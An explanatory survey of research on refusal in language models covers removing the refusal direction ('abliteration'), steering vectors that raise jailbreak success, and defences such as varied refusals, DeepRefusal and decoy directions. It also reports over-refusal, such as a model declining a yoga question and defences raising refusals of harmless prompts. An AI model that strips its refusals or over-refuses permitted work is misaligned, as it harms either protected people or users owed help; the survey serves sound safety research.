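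In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe a steering vector as a "control handle". Applying the vector changes the model's behaviour, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way, and other ways of changing it may work equally well. They reviewed 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence.

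Researchers would be more confident in a direction that kept working on new kinds of text, affected little besides its concept and combined predictably with other edits. The race direction that Karvonen and Marks took from short invented scenarios does well on new kinds of text, since it also reduced bias based on an applicant's college. Raj's sycophancy vectors did less well. Among those with a clear effect in the subject area they came from, the typical vector kept slightly under half of that effect in a different area.

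Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. An edit that changes how often a model refuses shows that intervening at that point affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

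## Refusal as a concept that can be erased

The best-known edit of this kind removes refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models, removing a single direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, so the result isn't specific to one developer's training.

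Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the refusal direction did little damage to other abilities. On three tests covering knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, the scores of the largest model in each family changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and some improved. Answering exam questions apparently doesn't depend on being able to refuse. By contrast, erasing part of speech badly damaged LLaMA 7B's predictions, because predicting a word depends on grammar.

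The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in each of the five largest models. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, subjects on which a model might otherwise refuse to answer.

Some of the loss on TruthfulQA may come from how they estimated the refusal direction. When Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) estimated it differently in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, scores fell about 40% less on average. They still fell in all seven models, so truthfulness and refusal may overlap to some extent.

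### The same algebra with a different aim

Erasing refusal uses nearly the same mathematics as erasing race and gender in hiring, but the labels, the test of success and the people who benefit are different.

| | Race or gender in hiring | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Who the text describes | Whether the request is harmful |
| Estimate | Difference in means | Difference in means |
| Edit | Set the component to the midpoint of the groups | Set it to zero, or to the average for accepted requests |
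| Success | The decision no longer depends on the group | The model no longer refuses |
| Who benefits | Mainly applicants | Mainly the person making the request |

Unlike the matched texts that Karvonen and Marks used, harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses them. A difference in means captures all of these differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could equally represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple description.

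Refusal also has no neutral midpoint as gender does, because the model has to either accept or refuse each request. When Marshall and colleagues used the average for accepted requests as the reference point in Llama 3 8B, a given setting produced nearly the same refusal rate for harmful and harmless requests. They had less complete control over refusal in some of the nine other models they tested.

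LEACE controlled refusal no better than affine concept editing, a simpler edit, and often did worse. The algebra may explain why. LEACE replaces the removed component with an estimate that still varies between prompts, while affine concept editing gives every prompt the same value. Neither edit gave complete control, so Marshall and colleagues wonder whether refusal might need nonlinear erasure.

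Removing refusal is also judged differently from erasing gender. Researchers who erase gender try to make it unreadable from the model's representations, and they test this with probes. Removing refusal succeeds if the model answers harmful requests, even if it still recognises them as harmful. In this respect, it is closer to steering than to strict erasure, even when the edit is a projection.

Erasing bias and removing refusal differ most clearly in whose interests they serve. An employer who edits race out of a screening model protects applicants, who have no control over the model. Someone who removes refusal usually does so for their own use, and this may harm the people the refusals protected. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), a paper on erasure during training, mentions both uses in its impact statement and describes the methods as closely related.

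But not every refusal protects somebody. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to investigate whether models refuse political requests because the requests are harmful or because they are political. They estimated the concept of politics by comparing 150 politically sensitive prompts with 150 prompts on other taboo subjects, then erased that concept. This is like erasing gender to test whether it influences a model's hiring decisions, except that the concept is politics and the decision is whether to refuse.

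After the edit, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on political prompts fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21% to 9%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Llama is highly sensitive to political content. That is plausible, but the refusal rate leaves out nonsensical answers, so damage to the model could distort the rate. The same edit made Llama Guard 3, which labels text as safe or unsafe, fail completely.

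### Refusal, harm or danger?

The yoga example fits more than one account of the direction. Adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous. Or it may have made the model refuse, and the model then gave the kind of reason that usually comes with a refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), tried to tell harmfulness and refusal apart by studying harmful requests that a model had mistakenly accepted and harmless ones that it had mistakenly refused. They compared the model's activations on these requests with its activations on requests it had handled correctly. The activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last word of the request, and by whether the model would refuse after the formatting markers that follow it. So the two concepts seem to be separate, and a model can represent a request as harmful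 but still accept it.

They also estimated a direction for harmfulness. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. The researchers then appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers about harmless requests to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

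A reader of the researchers' online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work in a shallow way, by prompting the model to produce words of refusal. This makes the test harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer when the model is asked whether a harmless request is harmful and a word that the refusal direction might encourage. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement.

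Other evidence supports separating harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one type of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar split among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Some features were active for every category of harmful request, and others only for particular categories. Suppressing the shared features affected refusal more, so the paper classifies them as refusal features and the category-specific ones as harm features that come earlier in the causal chain. These labels are uncertain, because a general feature for danger would also be active in every category.

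In some models, the refusal direction may capture little more than phrasing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that one small model's refusal direction consists of several features related to phrasing, and that only one of them produces the direction's causal effect. That feature makes the word "as" and its Chinese equivalent more likely, presumably to start phrases like "As an AI". The study compared refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so the same may not hold for safety refusals.

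### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their result as proof that a suitable direction exists, and didn't claim to have found the best one. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for others, and found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. Take N directions b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another. The cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_Nb_N, where no λ is negative

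and the researchers looked for cones in which every such r affects refusal. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the effect became less reliable as they added dimensions. Larger models seemed to support larger cones.

This is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, which requires only one direction for a label with two values. The theorem is about whether a linear predictor can recover the label from the activations, whereas the directions in a cone change what the model does.

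But the number of directions could be an artifact of the method, as it was when INLP removed dozens of them for gender. The directions in a cone might all act on the same mechanism.

Being at right angles doesn't settle this. If r and v are perpendicular vectors and v has length 1, removing v from an activation x leaves the component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

That holds only at the layer where the edit takes place. If a later layer uses the component along v to calculate the component along r, removing v also weakens the component along r. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with perpendicular refusal directions.

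The researchers therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met it, and their effects partly added up in the model where the researchers combined them. Changing a prompt's wording could also weaken one of the directions, which suggests that the model can use it in ordinary operation. These results are reasonable evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, the researchers used the same set of example answers as the target for every direction, and they note that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

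### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful or private requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real private individual. The other two are similar requests that the model should answer. This matching removes much of the difference in subject matter that complicates earlier estimates.

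They computed a direction for each type of refusal and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the directions were most similar, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models tested, so the two types have much in common.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them, and describe the shared part as dominant. These figures give no information beyond the cosines, because if the angle between two directions is θ, each has a component of cos(θ/2) along the halfway line. Even perpendicular directions would have components of 0.71.

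A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. Near the end of the network, the shared direction favoured words like "sorry" over words like "sure", while the difference between the two directions separated words about available information from words about law and privacy.

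Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. That order is less certain than they suggest, because the gap between the probes already appears in the early layers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) looked at 11 categories of prompts, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. The cosines between the categories' directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. These are lower than Son and colleagues' cosines, probably in part because the prompts in different categories cover different subjects.

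When Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, all 11 had a similar effect on how often models refused, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. For example, one made them stress that they weren't human, and another made them raise moral objections. The main results come from settings so strong that models refused nearly everything, which could hide differences in how well the directions work, but Joad and colleagues report the same general pattern at weaker settings.

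Removing a direction revealed more difference between the categories of refusal. Without the safety direction, models still refused many requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Sparse autoencoders found a small core of features common to all the categories and many others specific to one or a few, which may explain the remaining refusals. So no single direction covers every kind of refusal.

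*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) measured the change in wording more directly. In Gemma-2 9B, the direction for harmful requests was about 75 degrees from the one for questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions were. The model already refused these questions about itself. Adding a harmfulness direction left most of those refusals in place but raised the number of safety-related terms from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength had no such effect.

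Each direction comes from only ten prompts per category, and the activations have 3,584 dimensions. With so few examples in so many dimensions, some line will always separate the groups perfectly, so the angle is weak evidence. The effect on wording is stronger evidence because it held for all ten test prompts.

These differences matter most for mistaken refusals, the most sympathetic reason to reduce refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks such as translation or summarising, while mistaken refusals of harmless requests depend on the task and span more dimensions. Removing the shared direction reduced mistaken refusals only incidentally and disrupted refusals of harmful requests more. A developer who wants a less overcautious model therefore needs a more specific edit.

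### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models generate a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can exist in that text as well as in the activations. The activations affect the reasoning as the model generates it, and the reasoning then affects the answer.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* tracked a probe's estimate of refusal from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The estimate dropped sharply just before the answer in models that did badly on safety tests, but fell little or rose in models that did well. The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter, but the contrast suggests that looking only at the prompt would miss part of the process that leads a model to refuse or comply.

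Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested whether reasoning affects refusal in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When they left the model's original reasoning in place, editing the activations changed its final answers much less often than in ordinary chat models. They then gave the unedited model reasoning written while the activations were being edited. This text alone influenced many of the answers, so part of the edit's effect came through the reasoning.

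So the refusal direction is only part of what produces a refusal in this model. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to dwell on ethics and the edited reasoning left this out, but they didn't test whether those passages made the difference.

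## How edits made for other purposes change refusal

A developer who edits a model to make it less biased, or less prone to making things up, can unintentionally weaken refusal if the edit's direction partly opposes the refusal direction.

### What overlap does

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let v be a steering vector for some other trait. Adding v to an activation x changes the component along r by

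r·(x + v) − r·x = r·v = |v| cos θ

where |v| is the length of v and θ is the angle between v and r.

Suppose r is (1, 0), v is (−3, 4), and the model refuses any request whose component along r is above 4. Adding v to a request produces the trait the developer wants through the 4, but the −3 also lowers the refusal component. A harmful request at (8, 1) moves to (5, 5), and the model still refuses it. If someone rewords the request to get around the refusal, the new version might start at (5, 1). The model would refuse this version without steering, but steering moves it to (2, 5) and the model answers. Adding half of v would lower the refusal component by 1.5, and subtracting v would raise it by 3.

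Real models don't have such a sharp threshold. Still, the example shows how a steering vector could seem harmless on plain requests but do much more damage when combined with an attack.

### Steering towards unrelated traits

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in real models. They steered six open chat models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards and away from nine traits, such as sycophancy and openness. None of the steering vectors came from examples of refusal. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. They gave the models each request both in plain wording and with two simple, well-known attacks.

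Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. On plain requests, most changes were under 15 points. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change was 3.3 points on plain requests but 20.6 and 15.6 points under the two attacks. Its MMLU score moved by at most 3.2 points in the cases reported, so a developer who checked only general ability could easily have missed the problem.

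Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusal, as we might expect of a model that tries harder to please. Steering towards cooperation with other AI systems strengthened refusal, though it is less obvious why.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicted these effects well. For each model, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between each steering vector and the refusal direction, then compared it with how fast attack success rose as they steered harder. Under one of the attacks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Across all six models, it explained 61 to 92% on plain requests and 64 to 98% under the other attack. Each figure is based on only nine traits, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

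The same overlap had a much larger effect in some models than in others. Lowering the cosine by 0.1 added about 4 points of attack success per unit of steering strength in Llama 2 7B and about 19 points in Qwen2.5 32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive. But at the same steering strength, a longer vector changes the activations more, and they didn't scale the vectors to a common length, so longer vectors in the larger models may explain part of the difference.

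The most relevant trait for fairness is opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering a model towards anti-LGBTQ views made it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A developer trying to reduce bias would steer the other way. Li and colleagues report in an appendix that reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects, so steering a model away from anti-LGBTQ views made it more likely to answer harmful requests.

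One possible reason is that both directions partly represent objectionable content. The anti-LGBTQ vector comes from comparing bigoted answers with their opposites. If the model represents both bigotry and harmful requests as objectionable, subtracting that vector would also remove some of the refusal direction. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why a small overlap is not proof of safety

If overlap causes the problem, there is an obvious remedy, which is to project the refusal direction out of the steering vector before using it:

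v − (r·v)r = (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4)

Li and colleagues tried this, but it reduced the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25% in the five larger models, so most of the effect on refusal remained.

Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, so removing one may leave the others. Later layers may also turn what remains into a change in refusal. In the example, if a later layer subtracts a quarter of the second coordinate from the refusal component, adding (0, 4) still lowers refusal by 1. The cosine can therefore predict well which traits affect refusal even if most of the effect does not come directly from the refusal component.

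Other results suggest that the cosine isn't always a good predictor either. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another language model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a side effect. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and vectors with a higher cosine to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal more.

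One reason is that side effects, unlike similarity, depend on which trait is steered. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with a clear effect both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this, so no symmetric measure can predict both effects.

Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change at one layer shows up a few layers later. They fitted a matrix W to activations from ordinary, unsteered text, and predicted the effect of a vector v on a behaviour as

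p·(Wv)

where p is the direction of a linear probe for that behaviour at the later layer. Among the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, this method was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68 to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50 to 58% of the time. That is useful for deciding what to test first, but a method that gets a quarter of the signs wrong can't replace testing.

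Both teams studied Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain their different conclusions about refusal. Differences in their tests probably matter more. Li and colleagues used clearly harmful requests and chose the direction that controlled refusal best. Ong and colleagues used mostly ordinary prompts, with borderline requests as one of six sets, and estimated the refusal direction the same way as the other directions. The two studies suggest that a large overlap is a warning sign, but that a small one doesn't rule out a change in refusal.

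### Repairing a steering vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. Instead of using the standard refusal direction, they learned a new direction q for each steering vector, projected it out, and rescaled the result to the original length. They chose q to meet three requirements:

- **Safety.** On harmful requests, the steered model should be at least as likely to produce words of refusal as the unsteered model.
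- **The intended effect.** On prompts that bring out the trait, the repaired vector should produce nearly the same output as the original vector.
- **No extra false refusals.** On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the steered model should be no more likely to refuse than the unsteered model.

The first requirement is the goal, and the other two are limits on how far the method may go to achieve it. Training minimizes

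safety loss + λ₁(effect loss − limit₁) + λ₂(false-refusal loss − limit₂)

and adjusts the weights λ₁ and λ₂ as it goes. A weight rises while its limit is exceeded and falls once the limit is met, so nobody has to guess the right balance in advance.

The table shows attack success averaged over three traits (power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to accept correction) and seven conditions (plain requests and six attacks).

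| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Repaired vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked on three attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out of training. It kept an average of 88% of the steering effect in Qwen2.5 14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, false refusals rose by at most 3.2 points compared with no steering.

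Both limits were necessary. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with one trait, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points, and the model showed less of the intended trait than it had without steering because it refused so many questions.

In the Qwen models, attack success with the repaired vectors fell below its level without steering. The repaired vectors must therefore do more than stop causing harm, although Li and Kasneci describe the repair as removing a harmful component. The earlier example shows how this can happen. If q is (−0.8, 0.6), projecting it out of (−3, 4) leaves (0.84, 1.12), and rescaling that to the original length gives (3, 4). This keeps the original trait component but raises refusal by 3 instead of lowering it by 3.

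A fixed overlap does not fully explain how steering affects refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, strong steering in *either* direction weakened refusal under most of the attacks, whereas if overlap were the only cause, adding and subtracting a vector would have opposite effects. The harmful component also differs between steering vectors. The cosines between the directions that Li and Kasneci learned for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so a developer would probably need to repair each vector separately.

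### From adding vectors to erasing race and gender

Both studies of attack success add steering vectors, whereas the hiring edit erases a demographic direction, so their results don't measure how that edit affects refusal. Based on the algebra, its effect could be smaller than that of adding a steering vector.

Affine concept editing along a unit vector u, with reference value b, changes the component along the refusal direction by

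(b − u·x)(r·u)

Suppose the cosine between the gender direction and the refusal direction is 0.3. Along the gender direction, texts about women average 5 and texts about men average 3. Moving both averages to the midpoint, 4, lowers the average refusal component by 0.3 for texts about women and raises it by 0.3 for texts about men, so the changes cancel out across the two groups. Setting the gender component to zero instead lowers the average refusal component by 1.5 for texts about women and 0.9 for texts about men.

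So midpoint editing might even make refusal fairer by removing a difference in how readily the model refuses requests about women and men. However, Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, and this one-layer calculation does not account for how small changes could accumulate or interact.

Erasing race could also weaken refusal even if the race and refusal directions don't overlap, because a model may need to recognise that a request is about race to recognise that the request is racist. Sun and colleagues suspected something similar about biased word associations.

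*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test. It compared five editing methods, including directional ablation and affine concept editing, on three models. Edits meant to reduce bias typically changed attack success by 0.7 percentage points. Edits meant to remove refusal typically changed bias scores by 2.8 points, mostly for the worse. These figures are averages over all five methods, and the models differed greatly. Removing refusal made Llama 3.1 8B much worse on a test of whether it agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups, but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5 7B.

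The 0.7-point figure is only weak evidence that bias edits are safe. The edits did little to reduce bias, closing less than 20% of the gap between the models' original scores and a perfect score. Siu and colleagues had also screened out any edit that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. They tested only plain requests, on which Li and colleagues also found small effects, and they excluded requests for hate speech and stereotypes, where erasing race or gender seems most likely to matter. Their bias directions came from comparing right and wrong answers on bias tests, rather than texts about different groups.

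Without the screening step, an edit made for another purpose did weaken refusal. The edit steered Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the documents it was given, and it was applied only to prompts that seemed relevant. The model still started answering some harmful requests and became far more biased.

The effect of removing refusal on bias is hard to measure because a model that declines to answer can look unbiased. BBQ, one of the tests that Siu and colleagues used, includes questions that the text doesn't answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) gives an example in which a man and a woman are late for a meeting and the question is which one was the secretary. The unbiased answer is "unknown", so a model that avoids every sensitive question gets a perfect score on items like this. If removing refusal makes the model more willing to guess, its score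 gets worse even if its stereotypes are no stronger. BBQ also has versions in which the text does give the answer, and these can help separate bias from caution.

### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published study that erases race or gender from a language model and then measures refusal. Researchers could start with the open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, apply the same edit, and compare how often each model answers harmful requests before and after, with and without attacks meant to bypass refusal. They would also need harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check for false refusals.

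The results should separate requests that mention a demographic group from those that don't, because an average could hide opposite changes for different groups. Requests for hate speech need their own category. If refusal changes, zeroing the same directions would show whether the midpoint matters, and erasing random directions that disturb the model equally would show whether the change is specific to the race and gender directions.

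The reverse experiment would remove refusal from the same models and repeat the résumé test with the same details about the employer. The results might change, because post-training is the main source of refusal and also seems to amplify models' racial and gender preferences in hiring. But the gap between groups wouldn't be enough to judge the effect, because a more compliant model might shrink it by outputting "Yes" for nearly every candidate.

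## Making refusal harder to remove

Removing a single direction stops most refusals because ordinary safety training concentrates refusal in that direction. Developers can change the training, or edit the finished model, so that removing one direction stops far fewer refusals. They can also erase dangerous knowledge, so that the model has less harmful information to provide if it no longer refuses.

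### Why refusal ends up in one direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the concentration to the wording of refusals in the training data, many of which open the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". When a model trains to produce the first token of a refusal, each training step in effect tries to move the request's last-layer activation h to

h + γ(w − w̄)

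Here w is the vector that the output layer associates with that token, w̄ is the average of these vectors over all tokens, weighted by the model's current predictions, and γ is a small step size. If every refusal starts with "I", then w is the same for every harmful request, whatever its subject. All the steps push in much the same direction, and a difference in means finds it easily. (Training changes the weights rather than the activations, so the real movement only roughly follows this formula.)

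Labunets measures concentration by *stable rank*, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the largest amount of it that lies along any one direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line, and 4 if they are spread evenly over four perpendicular directions. For the opening tokens themselves, counting each distinct token as its own direction, it works out as

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals with the most common opening)

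The stable rank is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same token, and 4 if refusals are split evenly among four opening tokens. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the activations of harmful requests had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 after subtracting the average activation of harmless requests.

This suggests that varying how refusals begin could be a simple defence. Labunets tested it by training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the refusal direction.

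Varying the wording of refusals requires only different training text. But the evidence comes from one very small model and a few dozen artificial refusals. The study measured refusal and harmfulness, not general ability, so it is unknown whether the method makes the model less capable. Labunets thinks varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

### Longer refusals that give reasons

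Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, also blame short, formulaic refusals. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal by deleting its direction.) They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each one contains a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit statement of refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then trained three models on these refusals, along with 5,711 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs to keep the models useful.

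| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after the edit, original model | 20.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% |
| Refusals after the edit, longer refusals | 92.7% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| MMLU, original model | 47.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| MMLU, longer refusals | 46.4 | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MMLU, longer refusals, after the edit | 41.8 | 64.5 | 54.4 |

The training lowered MMLU scores by about 0.5 to 1.3 points. Removing the refusal direction afterwards lowered two of the models' scores by a further five points or so, whereas the same edit had lowered the original models' scores by less than two. Refusal seems to have become entangled with other abilities, so someone who tries to remove it gets a model that is less capable and still refuses.

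The refusal rates may be somewhat too high. A language model classified each answer as safe or unsafe, so a vague or garbled answer could count as a refusal, and only 89.1% of the edited Llama model's answers were coherent.

The explanation is also less certain than the result. Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that the edit reduces the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests more in the original models than in the retrained ones. But after the edit, the distance was 83.3 in the original Llama model, which answered most harmful requests, and 61.0 in the retrained one, which refused nearly all of them, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Refusals that start by describing their topic open differently for each topic, and Labunets's work suggests that this variety may matter as much as the reasons the refusals give.

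The longer answers have a cost for users too, since most people who receive a refusal don't need an overview and an ethical explanation.

### Learning to refuse without the direction

Instead of changing what a refusal looks like, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, train the model to refuse when part of its usual mechanism is missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, first estimates the refusal direction r, scaled to length 1. During training it then changes activations at random:

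x′ = x − m(r·x)r

This is directional ablation with a switch m that is either 1 or 0. The method selects each layer with probability one half, then each token within a selected layer with probability one half, so it removes the refusal component at about a quarter of layer-token positions. The model must still refuse, which forces it to rebuild the signal from whatever remains. Some training examples also include the beginning of a harmful answer, which the model must break off before refusing.

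Xie and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to prevent mistaken refusals. Training took about 45 minutes on one processor. After they removed the refusal direction, attack success was 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 92.5% without the defence, and zero in Gemma 7B, compared with 78.9%. It was also zero in Mistral 7B, but that test was less direct because it used a direction from another version of the model. The defence worked much less well in Llama 2 7B, where attack success fell only from 90.4% to 36.9%. Xie and colleagues say that a model's size, design and training data can affect how well the defence works, so a developer can't assume that a result will carry over to another model.

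MMLU scores hardly changed, but conversation quality scores fell in all four models, for example from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10 in Llama 3 8B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data also lowered these scores, by more in two of the models, so the random removal is probably not the main cause.

Training with removal makes the model more cautious. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, training without removal left attack success at 77.7%, and the model refused 20.0% of harmless test prompts. With removal at the usual rate, attack success fell to 3.3%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose to 28.5%. Removing the component everywhere brought attack success to zero, but the model then refused 49.5% of harmless prompts.

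### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal mechanism unchanged and try to mislead anyone searching for it. They rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model, so that each one reads the refusal component a of an activation and adds a vector in a *decoy* direction, perpendicular to the refusal direction. The amount added grows roughly with a² when a is large and positive, and stays small when a is negative, so harmful requests get a large decoy component and harmless ones mostly don't.

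Suppose harmful and harmless requests differ by 4 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 40 at right angles to it. The difference in means is then (4, 40), which is about 84 degrees away from the refusal direction. Where the decoy is absent, removing the difference-in-means direction from an activation of (4, 0) leaves (3.96, −0.40), so the refusal component is almost unchanged.

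This picture is incomplete. Where the decoy is present, the average harmful activation is at (4, 40) relative to the harmless one, and removing the same direction leaves (0, 0), because the edit makes the two means equal. Refusal must therefore survive in some other way, perhaps because later layers rebuild it. Besides setting the angle, Muhamed and colleagues simulate the removal of refusal while adjusting the decoys, and keep the decoys that leave the model's answers unchanged. This step is essential. In Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 85.1% of the time against the undefended model, 72.3% with random perpendicular decoys, and 1.8% with optimised ones.

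Across six model families, the defence kept average attack success below 10% under the standard edit. A run uses 256 example prompts and takes about two minutes on one processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the trained defences in the study. A hosting company could therefore apply it to models it didn't train.

In Llama 3 8B, the decoys lowered MMLU by 1.3 points and conversation quality from 7.89 to 7.38. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. Muhamed and colleagues reversed this last drop with a second erasure, projecting out a direction estimated from harmless prompts the model wrongly refused. The share answered rose to 99.2%, and resistance to the standard edit improved slightly.

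The protection was much weaker against attackers who adapted to the defence. In the worst case, attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the decoys and 58% of the time against the best of the trained defences. An automated search for weight edits succeeded 18% of the time against the decoys, but only 1.3% of the time against one of the trained defences. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that training spreads refusal across many weights, which a quick edit to a few neurons can't do.

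### How the defences compare

Each of these studies chose its own models and attacks. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran a broader comparison, with seven defences, eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks. One of the seven was their own method, which trains the model to reduce

(harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

measured along the difference in means. If the means are 5 and 3 and both variances are 0.5, this is 4, and training pushes it towards zero. Shrinking every activation wouldn't help, because that shrinks the top and bottom equally. Meanwhile, the model also trains to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

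LEACE also makes the means equal, but it edits a model that has already learned to depend on the difference between them, so Brugere and colleagues expect that it would remove refusal too. INSEP trains the model to refuse without that difference. Researchers who erase gender information worry that it will survive in forms a linear edit can't reach, and INSEP is meant to put refusal in such a form.

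Brugere and colleagues scored each defence by multiplying its safety under attack, the lowest of its three scores for answer quality, and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept. INSEP averaged 0.80 and the next best defence 0.56, while undefended models averaged 0.47. Every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one model.

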